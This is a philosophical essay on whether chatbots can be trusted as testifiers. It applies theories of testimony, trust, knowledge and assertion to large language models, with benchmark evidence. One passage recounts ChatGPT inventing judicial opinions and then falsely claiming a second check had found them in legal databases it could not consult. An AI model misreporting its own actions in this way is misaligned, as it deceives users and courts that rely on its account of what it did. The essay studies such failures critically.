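# Can AI systems be trusted as testifiers? Knowledge, commitment and communicative competence

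## What makes a speaker worth believing?

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so, as a source of belief or knowledge for the person told. A witness in court gives testimony, and so does a neighbour who mentions that the supermarket closes early tonight. The man she tells has only her word for it, but he believes her and does his shopping before dinner. People learn a great deal this way, including how blood circulates, where Australia is and their own date of birth.

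Now suppose he instead asks a chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers typed questions, and it replies, "The supermarket closes early tonight." The words are the same as his neighbour's, and they may well be true. But the neighbour has probably walked past the shop, has no reason to mislead him, and will have to face him tomorrow if she is wrong. Whether the chatbot's answer has comparable support, and whether it matters if it doesn't, depends on what a hearer needs from a speaker, which philosophers were debating long before chatbots existed.

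### When may a hearer take someone's word?

The argument starts from the hearer's vulnerability. A speaker may lie, be mistaken, or know the truth but put it so badly that the hearer comes away with a false belief, and he can seldom check for any of this during the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) calls this the Vulnerability Problem.

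Reductionists, following David Hume, answer that the hearer needs evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, formulates the view, he may believe a speaker if and only if he has positive reasons to think her testimony reliable and no good, unrebutted reason to think it false. The positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony themselves. The hearer perceives that she said it, remembers how such reports have turned out, and infers that this one is probably true. Testimony then "reduces" to these more basic sources, which gives the view its name.

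Global reductionists want hearers to have reasons to think that people in general mostly speak the truth. Such reasons are hard to get, because a hearer may need Bill's word to check Alice's reports and Carly's word to check Bill's, and so either goes round in a circle or never stops. Nobody has personally confirmed enough history or medicine to avoid this problem. Elizabeth Fricker, also a reductionist, raised a different objection in 1994, that testimony is too varied a category to have a single level of reliability. A person's friends, for example, are probably excellent witnesses to their own taste in music but much less reliable about politics.

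Local reductionists therefore ask only for evidence about this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. That seems more reasonable, but some cases are still difficult for the view. Three-year-olds learn from their parents before they can check their parents' record. A traveller in a strange country asks the first person he meets where his hotel is, and most people would think him justified in following her directions. Some philosophers add that, according to psychological evidence, people are poor at spotting false testimony, so requiring hearers to monitor speakers well would leave them with much less justified belief than they suppose they have.

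Anti-reductionists reject this demand. They hold that a hearer has a default right to believe what people tell him, and loses it only when something indicates that the testimony is false or likely to be. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, grounded this right in human nature: people are disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when to hold back. This view handles the child and the traveller well, but it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which records that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason either to doubt or to believe the notebook, and believing it would be odd. On Lackey's own hybrid view, the hearer needs enough positive reason to make his reliance not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable.

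The chatbot's sentence looks more like the notebook than the directions in the street. Much of the case for a default right to believe what we are told rests on facts about human beings. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several: moral upbringing teaches honesty, a reputation for falsehood is damaging, lying is seldom worth the trouble, and speakers know that hearers will reject wildly implausible claims. None of these carries over to a computer program without further argument. So a philosopher who would take a neighbour's word can still ask for evidence about a chatbot, and a reductionist would ask for evidence in both cases.

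### Competence, sincerity and the speaker's word

On the usual view, as Miranda Fricker put it in 2007, "epistemic trustworthiness requires the conjunction of competence and sincerity." Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, treats this formula as standard. He gives the example of a student who tells him she is from Vermont. In believing her, he presupposes, without thinking about it, that she knows where she is from and is sincerely telling him. Because she is competent, what she believes is probably true, and because she is sincere (she says only what she takes to be true), her words match what she believes. Putriningrum, in *The Importance of Sincerity*, lists Elizabeth Fricker's 1994 paper among the many accounts on which belief passes successfully from speaker to hearer only if the speaker is sincere.

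Another of Lackey's cases casts doubt on the chain. A creationist schoolteacher has read the textbooks on evolution and does not believe them, but she teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the children come to know this from her, although she doesn't know it herself, since she doesn't believe it. If that is right, a hearer can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says, provided that her words come from a good source. A pupil who found out might still feel that the teacher had not been entirely honest with the class, so learning something from a person's words seems to be different from being able to trust that person.

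Defenders of the assurance view build on that difference. They object to treating a speaker as a gauge, with her words indicating her beliefs and her beliefs indicating the facts. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) distinguishes telling someone something from merely asserting it (putting it forward as true) in his presence. Roughly, on Hinchman's definition, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer that *p* if and only if the hearer recognises that, in asserting *p*, she intends him to gain a prima facie entitlement to believe *p* through this very recognition. A prima facie entitlement is one that holds unless something defeats it. The speaker invites the hearer to trust her, and the invitation itself is supposed to give him a reason to believe *p*.

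Hinchman supports this with a case in which the invitation fails. A man plainly needs to know the time, a woman tells him it is noon, and he treats her remark as no reason to think so. She has a right to feel slighted. She would have no such complaint if he had merely overheard her telling somebody else, or if he doubted only her watch, having seen her bang it against a lamp-post. The speaker has obligations in return. If someone later challenges the man's belief, he can go back to her and ask for her reasons, and if she has none, she has misled him.

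Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that when a speaker tells someone something, she openly assumes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes her utterance a reason to believe. A review of his later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives an example. If a man gets up from the couch and heads for the fridge, obviously after another beer, his friends have evidence that there is beer in the fridge, but he has promised them nothing. If he tells them there is beer in the fridge, he gives them a right to complain if there is none. The review suggests that this right explains why his assurance counts as a reason, since a speaker would be unlikely to give others a right to complain unless she had good grounds for what she said.

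It is less clear that an assurance can support a belief by itself. In Lackey's example, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears unnoticed. She knows as much about the friend as you do and is as good a judge of testimony. Nobody has assured her of anything, yet her belief seems no worse than yours. Moran accepts that she gets the same reason to believe, much as ordinary motorists can expect others to keep roughly to the speed limit although only the police may enforce it. But then the assurance starts to look like a piece of evidence, though an unusual one. Putriningrum adds that people who speak sincerely and off the cuff often don't have a clear idea of what they are committing themselves to, which weakens their assurance. These objections seem strong against the claim that a speaker's guarantee is enough to support a belief, but much weaker against the observation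 that someone who tells you something owes you an answer if it turns out false.

### Trust and reliance

Philosophers usually describe what a speaker owes a listener by distinguishing trust from reliance. A person who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed if it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed him. Annette Baier, whose work on trust shaped this discussion, held that trust is dependence that can be betrayed. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept one morning, they would have been late but could not have blamed him. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, changes the story so that a neighbour asks Kant the time. If he knows that his watch is unreliable and reads the time off it without warning her, he has let her down, and she may resent it.

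Fricker takes the distinction between a source of information and an informant from Edward Craig. Kant is a source of information in the original story and an informant in the altered one. A person can be a source of information without speaking. For example, if a friend comes home from a match with a sunburned nose, others can tell that it was sunny.

Baier thought that reliance becomes trust when it depends on the other person's goodwill. Richard Holton objected that estranged parents with no goodwill towards each other may still trust each other with the children, while a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Katherine Hawley proposed that commitment makes the difference instead. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch because he misjudges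 quantities. Someone who lives off the leftovers relies on him but has no grounds for complaint on the day he finishes his food. If they had planned to share lunch, though, she could fairly expect an apology.

Hawley's *How to be trustworthy* (2019) develops this into a general account, on which being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. Some commitments are unspoken. *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* (University of St Andrews) gives the example of a best friend who has never promised to help in hard times but whose absence would still be a betrayal. For Hawley, to assert something is to promise to speak truthfully and, in the same act, to keep or break that promise. A speaker therefore needs competence as well as good intentions, because well-meaning people who take on too much end up breaking their word. This seems to imply that a trustworthy speaker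 sometimes declines to answer, since each answer is a new promise.

It is not yet clear what sort of thing can make a commitment. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that machinery can be relied on, "but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted," which implies that an artificial agent could be trusted. Her later *From Trust to Trustworthiness* begins with what she calls basic trustworthiness. One person is trustworthy to another in some domain if she is competent in it and would take his counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Someone who acts from fear of punishment does not qualify, because she is responding to the threat and would stop if it were removed.

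Basic trustworthiness is of little use if others can't recognise it. A colleague might be good at tax returns and glad to help with one, but if nobody can tell, they won't know to ask her. Jones writes, "Unsignalled or unreliably signalled trustworthiness is no use to us." She therefore describes a rich trustworthiness, which includes signalling to others that they can rely on you. To do this, a person has to know the limits of her own competence, so that she neither advertises abilities she lacks nor hides ones she has. She also has to understand what others will take as a signal, including signals she sends unintentionally through her job or manner, and correct any impression that she can do more than she can.

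### Three conditions on a trustworthy testifier

Put together, these accounts suggest three requirements, and they line up well with the ways in which the Vulnerability Problem lets a hearer down.

The *knowledge condition* is that a trustworthy testifier, someone who gives testimony, must know what she says or at least be competent about it. "Competent" is included partly because of cases like the creationist teacher. A man might direct a tourist to the museum clearly and in good faith, and be mortified to learn that it moved across town last year. His only failing as a speaker is that he doesn't know where the museum is. If the museum had moved back that morning, his directions would have been right, but only by luck.

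The *commitment condition* is that a speaker say what she takes to be true, stand by it and answer for it. It includes both sincerity and the responsibility that Moran, Hinchman and Hawley noticed. An estate agent who knows that a cellar floods every winter but tells a buyer in plain words that it is dry is knowledgeable and clear, but fails this condition by lying. An agent who told the truth but disowned it when questioned ("I never said you could rely on that") would also fall short, though less seriously.

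*Communicative competence* is the ability to convey a claim, and how far to rely on it, without misleading the hearer. Suppose a mountain guide tells a family that the path to the hut is fine. She walked it yesterday, she means what she says and she would answer for it, but she means that it is fine for people with crampons, and the family are wearing trainers. Jones's rich trustworthiness belongs largely here, as does calibration, the agreement between how sure a speaker is and how often she is right. If a guide sounded equally certain about every path, her clients could not tell when she knew a path was safe and when she was guessing.

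A speaker can meet all three conditions without anyone being able to tell. For Craig, a good informant must be likely to be right, be open with what she knows, and have some feature that lets an inquirer recognise this. Being up a tree is one such feature, since someone there can obviously see whether a predator is coming. Fricker notes that the ordinary idea of a knower drops the last requirement, because people can know things that nobody realises they know. Her example of what can result, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man on trial for a rape he did not commit. He knows what happened and tells the court, but the jurors' prejudice keeps them from believing him. Conversely, confidence tricksters are believed because they seem honest without being so.

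The dispute between reductionists and their opponents has some practical importance here. If hearers have a default right to believe what they are told, a trustworthy speaker may be most of what they need. But if they must have evidence first, as reductionists hold, a speaker's trustworthiness does them little good until they can detect it.

### How a language model produces an answer

Chatbots run on large language models, and how these models work bears on all three conditions. Engineers train a model on huge collections of text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. To produce an answer, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each prediction depends on everything earlier in the conversation, so, as Magnus points out, small differences in how a user words a question can change the reply.

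After this first stage, a model will continue any text plausibly, which is not yet the same as answering questions. Post-training, the next stage, shapes how it answers. Engineers show the model examples of good replies, collect ratings of its own replies from people or other models, and adjust it to make highly rated replies more likely. They also reward it for correctly solving problems whose answers a computer can check, for instance in mathematics or programming. Magnus mentions that the work also included tagging offensive and toxic passages, for which OpenAI hired Kenyan workers through a subcontractor. Post-training affects tone as well as content, including how often the model says "probably" or "I don't know".

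The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. If a model gives "six" a probability of 0.7 and "eight" a probability of 0.2 after "Tonight the supermarket closes at", about one reply in five will give eight as the closing time. Operators can reduce the randomness by having the program favour the most likely word, but a user who asks the same question twice may still get two different answers. Companies also revise their models, sometimes between one conversation and the next. For reasons like these, Magnus doubts that a single percentage of true outputs would mean much for chatbots, although engineers who speak of trustworthy AI often mean roughly that kind of reliability.

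Many chatbots can now also use search tools. The program sends a query to a search engine and adds the text of the pages it finds to the conversation, and the model uses that text when predicting its answer. The answer can still misreport the pages, but it no longer depends on training text alone. Without such a tool, a chatbot's claim to have looked something up is just more predicted text. In 2023 a court fined two lawyers who had cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of the lawyers questioned whether the opinions existed, ChatGPT answered that a second check had turned them up in legal databases, which, as Magnus notes, it had no means of consulting. Similarly, a chatbot with a search tool may get the supermarket's closing time from the shop's own website, but without one it gives whatever hour the training text made likely.

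## Does a language model know what it says?

Philosophers disagree about the knowledge condition, the requirement that a speaker must know something in order to pass it on. The condition seems to need little defence, since someone who wants to know when the supermarket closes should ask a person who knows. The disagreement matters more when the speaker is a language model, which may not be able to know anything.

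### Must a testifier know?

When someone learns a fact by being told, it is natural to think that the speaker knew it and passed that knowledge on. Philosophers call this the transmission view. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) lays out the reasoning behind it: the hearer didn't know the fact before, so he must have learned it because the speaker knew it.

Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher, whose pupils learn about evolution from her although she doesn't believe in it, is meant to refute this view. Carter and Nickel report in *On Testimony and Transmission* that critics deny it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a way to defend the view. Several philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Elizabeth Fricker, require only that the first speaker in a chain of testimony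 know what is said, by some means other than being told. The biologists who wrote the teacher's books presumably had such knowledge. Lackey, Carter and Nickel have objected to this version too. But if it is right, people could learn from a speaker who knows nothing about the subject, as long as the first speaker in the chain had the knowledge.

Another reason to want speakers to know what they say is that knowledge may be what entitles them to say it. Under Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, one must assert something only if one knows it. As evidence, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* notes that a speaker who answers a challenge with "I don't know", "I think so" or "probably" seems to be retreating from her original claim. Williamson also argues from lotteries, as *no norm of assertion* recounts. Suppose you have bought one of a million tickets, and the organisers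 have drawn a different number but not yet announced it. It still seems wrong to say flatly, "My ticket did not win", even though this is true and the odds strongly support it. A rule against saying false things can't explain why, but the knowledge norm can, since plausibly nobody knows such a thing from the odds alone.

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2021) think this sets the standard far too high. In one of their examples, John is bringing takeaway to dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that it will be Indian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian," which is an ordinary thing to say. In another, a game-show contestant admits that he doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. The host tells him to guess, and he answers, "The war started in 1760." He was right to answer, even though the date is wrong. On their account, a speaker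 should say what she believes, but belief is a weak attitude, and it can be sensible to believe a claim on thin evidence if the claim is informative enough.

Their opponents reply that Liam is predicting and the contestant is guessing, so neither is asserting anything. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has found an independent way to separate assertions from predictions and guesses. Either way, nobody comes to know from Liam's answer what is for dinner.

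A speaker can therefore be entitled to say something without being a source of knowledge about it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the dose of a medicine wants more than a permissible guess. Even the weak account requires speakers to believe what they say, and many philosophers do not accept that language models do.

### Does a model have beliefs?

Magnus denies that a language model knows what it says. He argues that knowledge, on most accounts, requires belief, and chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense, so they don't know anything. He leaves open what belief ultimately is, but also doubts that chatbots have knowledge because they have only a model of discourse. They have learned how people talk, but have no separate model of the things people talk about. A language model trained on records of chess games mixed with commentary and gossip, for example, might play decently for a while,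 then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer instead of moving.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) similarly describes text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which true and false continuations come from the same probability distribution and nothing inside the model distinguishes them.

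*Are language models rational?* (2024) explains why a model's apparent knowledge doesn't show that it has beliefs. People can learn things from a model because it stores information, but the same is true of an atlas. The paper also explains that for a state to count as a belief, it must be defective simply by being false. There is nothing wrong with a man falsely imagining that he is the head chef at a French restaurant, but if he believes it, his belief is defective even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen.

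The best-known early evidence that models represent more than words comes from the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT model, Othello-GPT, only on games in standard notation, and it learned to suggest mostly legal moves. They also found a representation of the board inside the model, and altering it changed the model's output. Magnus accepts the result but points out that a chatbot, unlike Othello-GPT, is also trained on debates about the game's history and analysis of Shakespeare's play, so whatever model of the board it has is "merely a virtual model inside its model of all of discourse."

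This reply seems weak. If a program keeps track of the board and uses that to choose its moves, it is hard to see why also storing Shakespeare criticism should disqualify it. Human players know gossip about the game too. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) gives a better reason for caution. Othello is finite and rule-governed, and the list of moves determines the board. Reynolds expects internal models to be strongest in cases like this and weaker where the relevant facts never got into the text.

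In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for something like belief about ordinary facts in 12 models. They used probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to sort statements into true, false and neither. Statements labelled true counted as beliefs. They then measured how well each belief held up alongside other statements that the model didn't reject. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

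On a scale from 0 to 1, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities but 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. Stability also predicted how much beliefs shifted when the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

How much this supports attributing beliefs to language models depends on what belief requires. Herrmann and Levinstein, cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), suggest four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Dies and colleagues have some evidence of coherence, since their probability estimates needed only small adjustments to become consistent with one another, and the conversations are relevant to the use condition. However, the probes learned from statements that people had already labelled,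 so they might be detecting what people generally accept as true, which a good enough model of discourse would also contain.

Evidence about older models was more mixed. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, treated belief as a matter of degree and measured how confident GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were when given various kinds of evidence. Both became more confident when the evidence was good. But conflicting evidence significantly lowered confidence only in GPT-4o, and only when the researchers asked it to state its confidence in words or numbers.

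The models of 2026 do things that are hard to explain if they have learned only how people talk. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid motion, and a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody had written these arguments down for a model to imitate. But the paper also reports errors of the kind Magnus would expect. In 8% of wrong answers, a model missed a detail that the question had changed, and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

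Current models seem to represent some parts of the world and use those representations when they answer, although learned patterns of wording can still override them. The claim that a chatbot has only words therefore now looks too strong, though some philosophers will want more than such representations before they speak of belief.

### From belief to knowledge

Philosophers disagree about what a belief needs in order to count as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro et al., 2024) surveys about 100 philosophers and computer scientists and adapts five definitions of knowledge to language models. One comes from Crispin Sartwell, who holds that knowledge is simply true belief. He doesn't count a lucky guess as knowledge, because he doesn't think a guess is a belief.

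Even this simple definition takes some care to apply to a model. High probability can't be enough for belief, because a model gives fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. Fierro and colleagues instead require high confidence in a claim relative to its alternatives. To believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model must clearly favour "Canberra" over "Sydney" and "Melbourne". By that standard, today's models surely know many things.

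Most philosophers would say that Sartwell's definition lets in too much, because a person can sincerely believe something true by luck. In the standard example, someone glances at a stopped clock at the moment it shows the right time. He has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) finds similar luck in models that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. It borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding and succeeding through competence, and concludes that the models succeed but not through competence. That may be too harsh, because people recognise faces very competently and still explain poorly how they do it. A bad explanation alone therefore doesn't show that an answer was lucky.

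The safety condition is a more direct test. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) states that a belief is safe if it is true in all the closest possible worlds in which the agent holds it. A possible world is a way things might have been, and the closest ones differ only slightly from how things are. The man with the stopped clock fails this test because he would have formed a false belief if he had looked five minutes later. Williamson regards safety as necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

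### Pritchard's case against generative AI

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) uses the safety condition on knowledge to argue that people can't gain knowledge by trusting a model, even one that is nearly always right. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Trusting any source of information involves relying on it.
2. It is appropriate to rely on a source only if its answers are safe.
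3. Knowledge requires safety too.
4. The answers of generative AI are mostly true but unsafe.
5. So generative AI is untrustworthy, and trusting it is not a route to knowledge.

Pritchard also argues that a model can't deserve the kind of trust people place in one another, because it doesn't understand what it says and so can't believe it. The numbered argument applies to a model considered as a mere device, so it doesn't depend on this claim.

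The first premise is hard to dispute. To support the second, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. It is statistically reliable, but most people would refuse to jump with it. He says skydivers carry a reserve parachute so that they could not easily end up without a working one.

This is convincing about parachutes, but perhaps less so about information. One of Pritchard's own examples of trust is a golfer who trusts his weather app. The golfer knows that tomorrow's forecast could easily be wrong, but it is still reasonable for him to pack a raincoat if the app predicts rain. How safe a source needs to be seems to depend on what happens if it is wrong.

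The third premise has wider support, and the conclusion about knowledge depends only on it and the fourth. Pritchard returns to the lottery example. Someone who concludes from the odds that his ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but he doesn't know it, because he would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. He would know if he read the result in a respected newspaper, because newspapers take care to print the right numbers. Pritchard asks how you would feel if a friend tore up your ticket just because of the odds.

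Most of the argument depends on the remaining premise, the fourth. Pritchard's evidence for it is that models hallucinate, producing fluent falsehoods that include references to sources that don't exist. When a user points out a falsehood, the model usually withdraws it immediately. A liar would be more likely to insist on it, and a confused expert would at least have been trying to get it right. Pritchard infers that accuracy was never essential to the model's standard for a good answer, and he adopts Johan Fredrikzon's term "epistemic indifference". Citing work that Su and colleagues published in 2019, several years before ChatGPT, he adds that models may describe one picture correctly and another wildly wrongly even when people can't tell the two apart.

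If he is right about indifference, a model can easily produce falsehoods, but it doesn't follow that it could easily have answered a particular question falsely. A model that could easily invent a reference to an obscure legal case may be in no danger of getting the capital of France wrong. Safety is a property of particular answers, so a general tendency to hallucinate doesn't show how many answers are unsafe.

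### Two models with the same accuracy

Two models can be equally reliable but differ in safety. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions several times. The steady model always gets the same 90 right and the other ten wrong. The wobbly model has a 90% chance of getting any question right on each try. If the tries are independent, the expected results are as follows.

| Number of questions, out of 100 | Steady model | Wobbly model |
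|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 90 | 90 |
| Right on all four of four tries | 90 | about 66 |
| Right on at least one of four tries | 90 | almost 100 |
| Right on most of five tries | 90 | about 99 |

Asking each question only once can't distinguish the models, because they are equally reliable. But the steady model's true answers would have been true on any other try, while each true answer from the wobbly model had a one in ten chance of being false, just through the random choice of words. Only the steady model gives safe answers, and it does so on 90 questions.

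Consistency alone does not make a model's answers safe. If a model says every day that the supermarket closes at eight, it is right today only because today happens to be an ordinary Tuesday. Its answers are safe when the facts could not easily have been different, as with the capital of Australia, or when its answers would have changed if the facts had.

The other difficulty is that the user doesn't know which ten questions the steady model gets wrong. His 90 true beliefs are safe if his method is "ask this model this question", but not if it is "ask this model whatever I want to know", because he could easily have picked one of the ten. Epistemologists call the question of how to describe the method the generality problem. Reynolds notes that it is acute for language models, because training, prompts and tools allow many descriptions of the process that produced an answer.

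The wobbly model's errors are easier to correct. A user who asks it the same question five times and takes the most common answer will be right about 99% of the time. Asking the steady model again doesn't help, because it will give the same 90 right answers and ten wrong ones.

### What Humanity's First Exam measures

Real models fall somewhere between the two, and Kelly and colleagues have measured roughly where. Their benchmark contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change surface details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without search or other tools.

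The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question in a family four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The fall is large partly because 16 correct answers in a row is a strict test. A purely wobbly model that was right 97% of the time on every question would pass for only about 61% of families. The best models did much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions, as the steady model's are. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

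Asking variants of a question comes closer to testing for safety than simply repeating it would. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) considers using the distance between data points to decide which possible situations count as close to the actual one, and a slightly altered question is close in this sense. The correct answer may also change between variants, so a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but there were very few errors on the other three questions, so testing only those three would not have revealed the problem.

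Still, the scores don't measure how often a model's everyday answers are unsafe. The researchers deliberately kept only questions and variants that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the benchmark overrepresents difficult cases. About 73% of wrong answers came from misinterpreting images. On families that used only text, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict measure. Most of the questions also contain everything needed to answer them, whereas someone who asks when a shop closes needs a fact from outside the conversation.

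People make mistakes on these questions too. Without tools, they got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, and nobody tested whether they would get them right 16 times in a row. If an occasional mistake on an easy task made a source unsafe in general, many competent human witnesses would be unsafe too. Pritchard's fourth premise therefore seems true of some of what models say, but not all of it.

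### Do search tools and proof checkers help?

A model that answers from its training alone cannot account for changes that happened afterwards. Letting it look things up could help, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that with such additions the system "becomes more convincing rather than more knowing," because the process that generates the text is the same as before.

Reynolds takes a more useful approach. He assesses what he calls an arrangement, which is the model together with whatever records, tools, checkers and human reviewers are active for a given task. He then asks whether a new fact could reach the arrangement and correct its answer. This requires a check that can detect the discrepancy without repeating the model's mistake. The discrepancy must also be specific enough to act on, and the answer must improve as a result.

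On this approach, a chatbot that reads the supermarket's website this evening is in a much better position than one that answers from memory. If the shop had decided to close at six, the page would have listed that time and the answer would probably have changed. The neighbour's word is worth having largely for the same reason, since she walked past and saw the sign. But search can fail while appearing to work. Reynolds mentions out-of-date indexes, passages cut off halfway, and pages that resemble the question in wording but don't answer it. Search also doesn't help with something that no record contains, such as a patient's current blood pressure.

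Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case in which a tool can make an answer safe. A theorem could not have been false, so any belief in it is trivially safe, but a careless method of proof could easily have led to a false belief about some other statement. A model that writes a proof in prose may produce a flawed one that reads as well as a sound one. If it writes the proof in Lean, the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. Readers then no longer have to trust the model's reasoning, though they must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

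Reynolds argues that post-training with computer-checked rewards can improve a model's later answers without making them correctable, because the checker is no longer running when the user asks a question. A model that learned arithmetic this way still can't check whether today's sales figure is right.

Pritchard can accept most of this. He allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support, such as from checking what it tells them. But when the search or the proof checker is built into the product, users may trust the product without checking anything themselves, and their beliefs can still be safe if the built-in check is good enough. Pritchard's conclusion is therefore much stronger against a model answering from memory about obscure or recent matters than against chatbots in general.

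### Traces of other people's testimony

Without tools, a model depends on what people wrote, so the revised transmission view is relevant again. The biologists knew about human evolution, and what they wrote helped to train the model. Perhaps the model, like the creationist teacher, passes on what it doesn't itself know.

Reynolds accepts part of this comparison. In his view, a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing." The text was shaped by people observing, measuring and correcting one another, which can make the model's answers more accurate, but only if the corrections were aimed at getting the facts right and their effects survived training. A model trained on dense propaganda would also inherit a stable pattern, but one shaped by what pleased the party or persuaded the audience.

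He also predicts that training will preserve general patterns better than particulars. A model may describe a well-documented disease accurately and then invent the title of a paper about it, because thousands of texts describe the disease consistently and few mention the paper. This makes a model a strange link in a chain of testimony. Unlike the teacher, who could have told her pupils which books she had read, a model blends an enormous number of sources and usually keeps no record of which ones supported a given sentence.

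A user may well learn from a model something that a biologist once knew, at least on subjects where the written record is plentiful and settled. Reynolds denies that this makes the model a testifier. The model took no part in the original exchanges between people who told each other things, and he argues that when it answers a user, no speaker takes responsibility for what is said.

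## Can a language model make an assertion, and who answers for a false one?

Reynolds remarks that no speaker takes responsibility for a chatbot's answer. This problem would remain even if the chatbot knew more. If a neighbour wrongly tells a man that the supermarket closes early, he can ask her why she said so. If a chatbot produces the same sentence, even from excellent sources, it can be unclear whether anyone has told him anything, or whom he should complain to if it is false. Philosophers have mostly asked whether a chatbot can make assertions at all, while courts have had to decide who is liable when its answers are false.

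### What asserting adds to a true sentence

People often say true sentences without asserting them. Someone might say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone or practise the pronunciation (Williams and Bayne 2024, *Chatting with Bots*). Gottlob Frege noticed that this also happens within ordinary assertions. A speaker who says that if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street, hasn't claimed that it is raining (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Assertion*). Philosophers say that words used in these ways lack assertoric force. Donald Davidson pointed out that no word or sign could guarantee this force, because an actor on stage could use the same sign.

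Robert Brandom explains the difference by saying that an assertion commits the speaker to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and authorises her hearers to assert whatever follows from it. Suppose a woman tells a colleague that the 8.15 train isn't running. He can now tell others, and if they ask how he knows, he can refer them to her. She then has to give her grounds (she saw the departure board), point them to whoever told her, or take the claim back. John MacFarlane, who revised Brandom's account, adds that she can end the commitment only by withdrawing the claim.

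Charles Sanders Peirce had earlier emphasized penalties, holding that an asserter makes herself liable to blame if what she said is false and she has no good excuse. In human life, the duty to defend a claim and the liability to blame usually go together, but a program might answer every challenge with reasons and correct itself when shown to be wrong, even though nobody could sensibly blame it for anything. Some of the disagreement about chatbots seems to arise because a chatbot looks much more like an asserter on Brandom's description than on Peirce's.

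Speakers can also weaken their commitment to a claim with "probably" or strengthen it with "I swear". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this flexibility to argue against Hawley's view that to assert something is to promise to speak truthfully. "Maybe I will do it" is a good assertion, but "I promise that maybe I will do it" isn't really a promise. So asserting is probably not a kind of promising, though both create an obligation to the listener.

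### Could anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next word fails the first requirement, because its text need only be a likely continuation. Fine-tuning a model for correctness, or for sticking to its sources, may give its outputs that function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that even fine-tuned models cannot be sanctioned.

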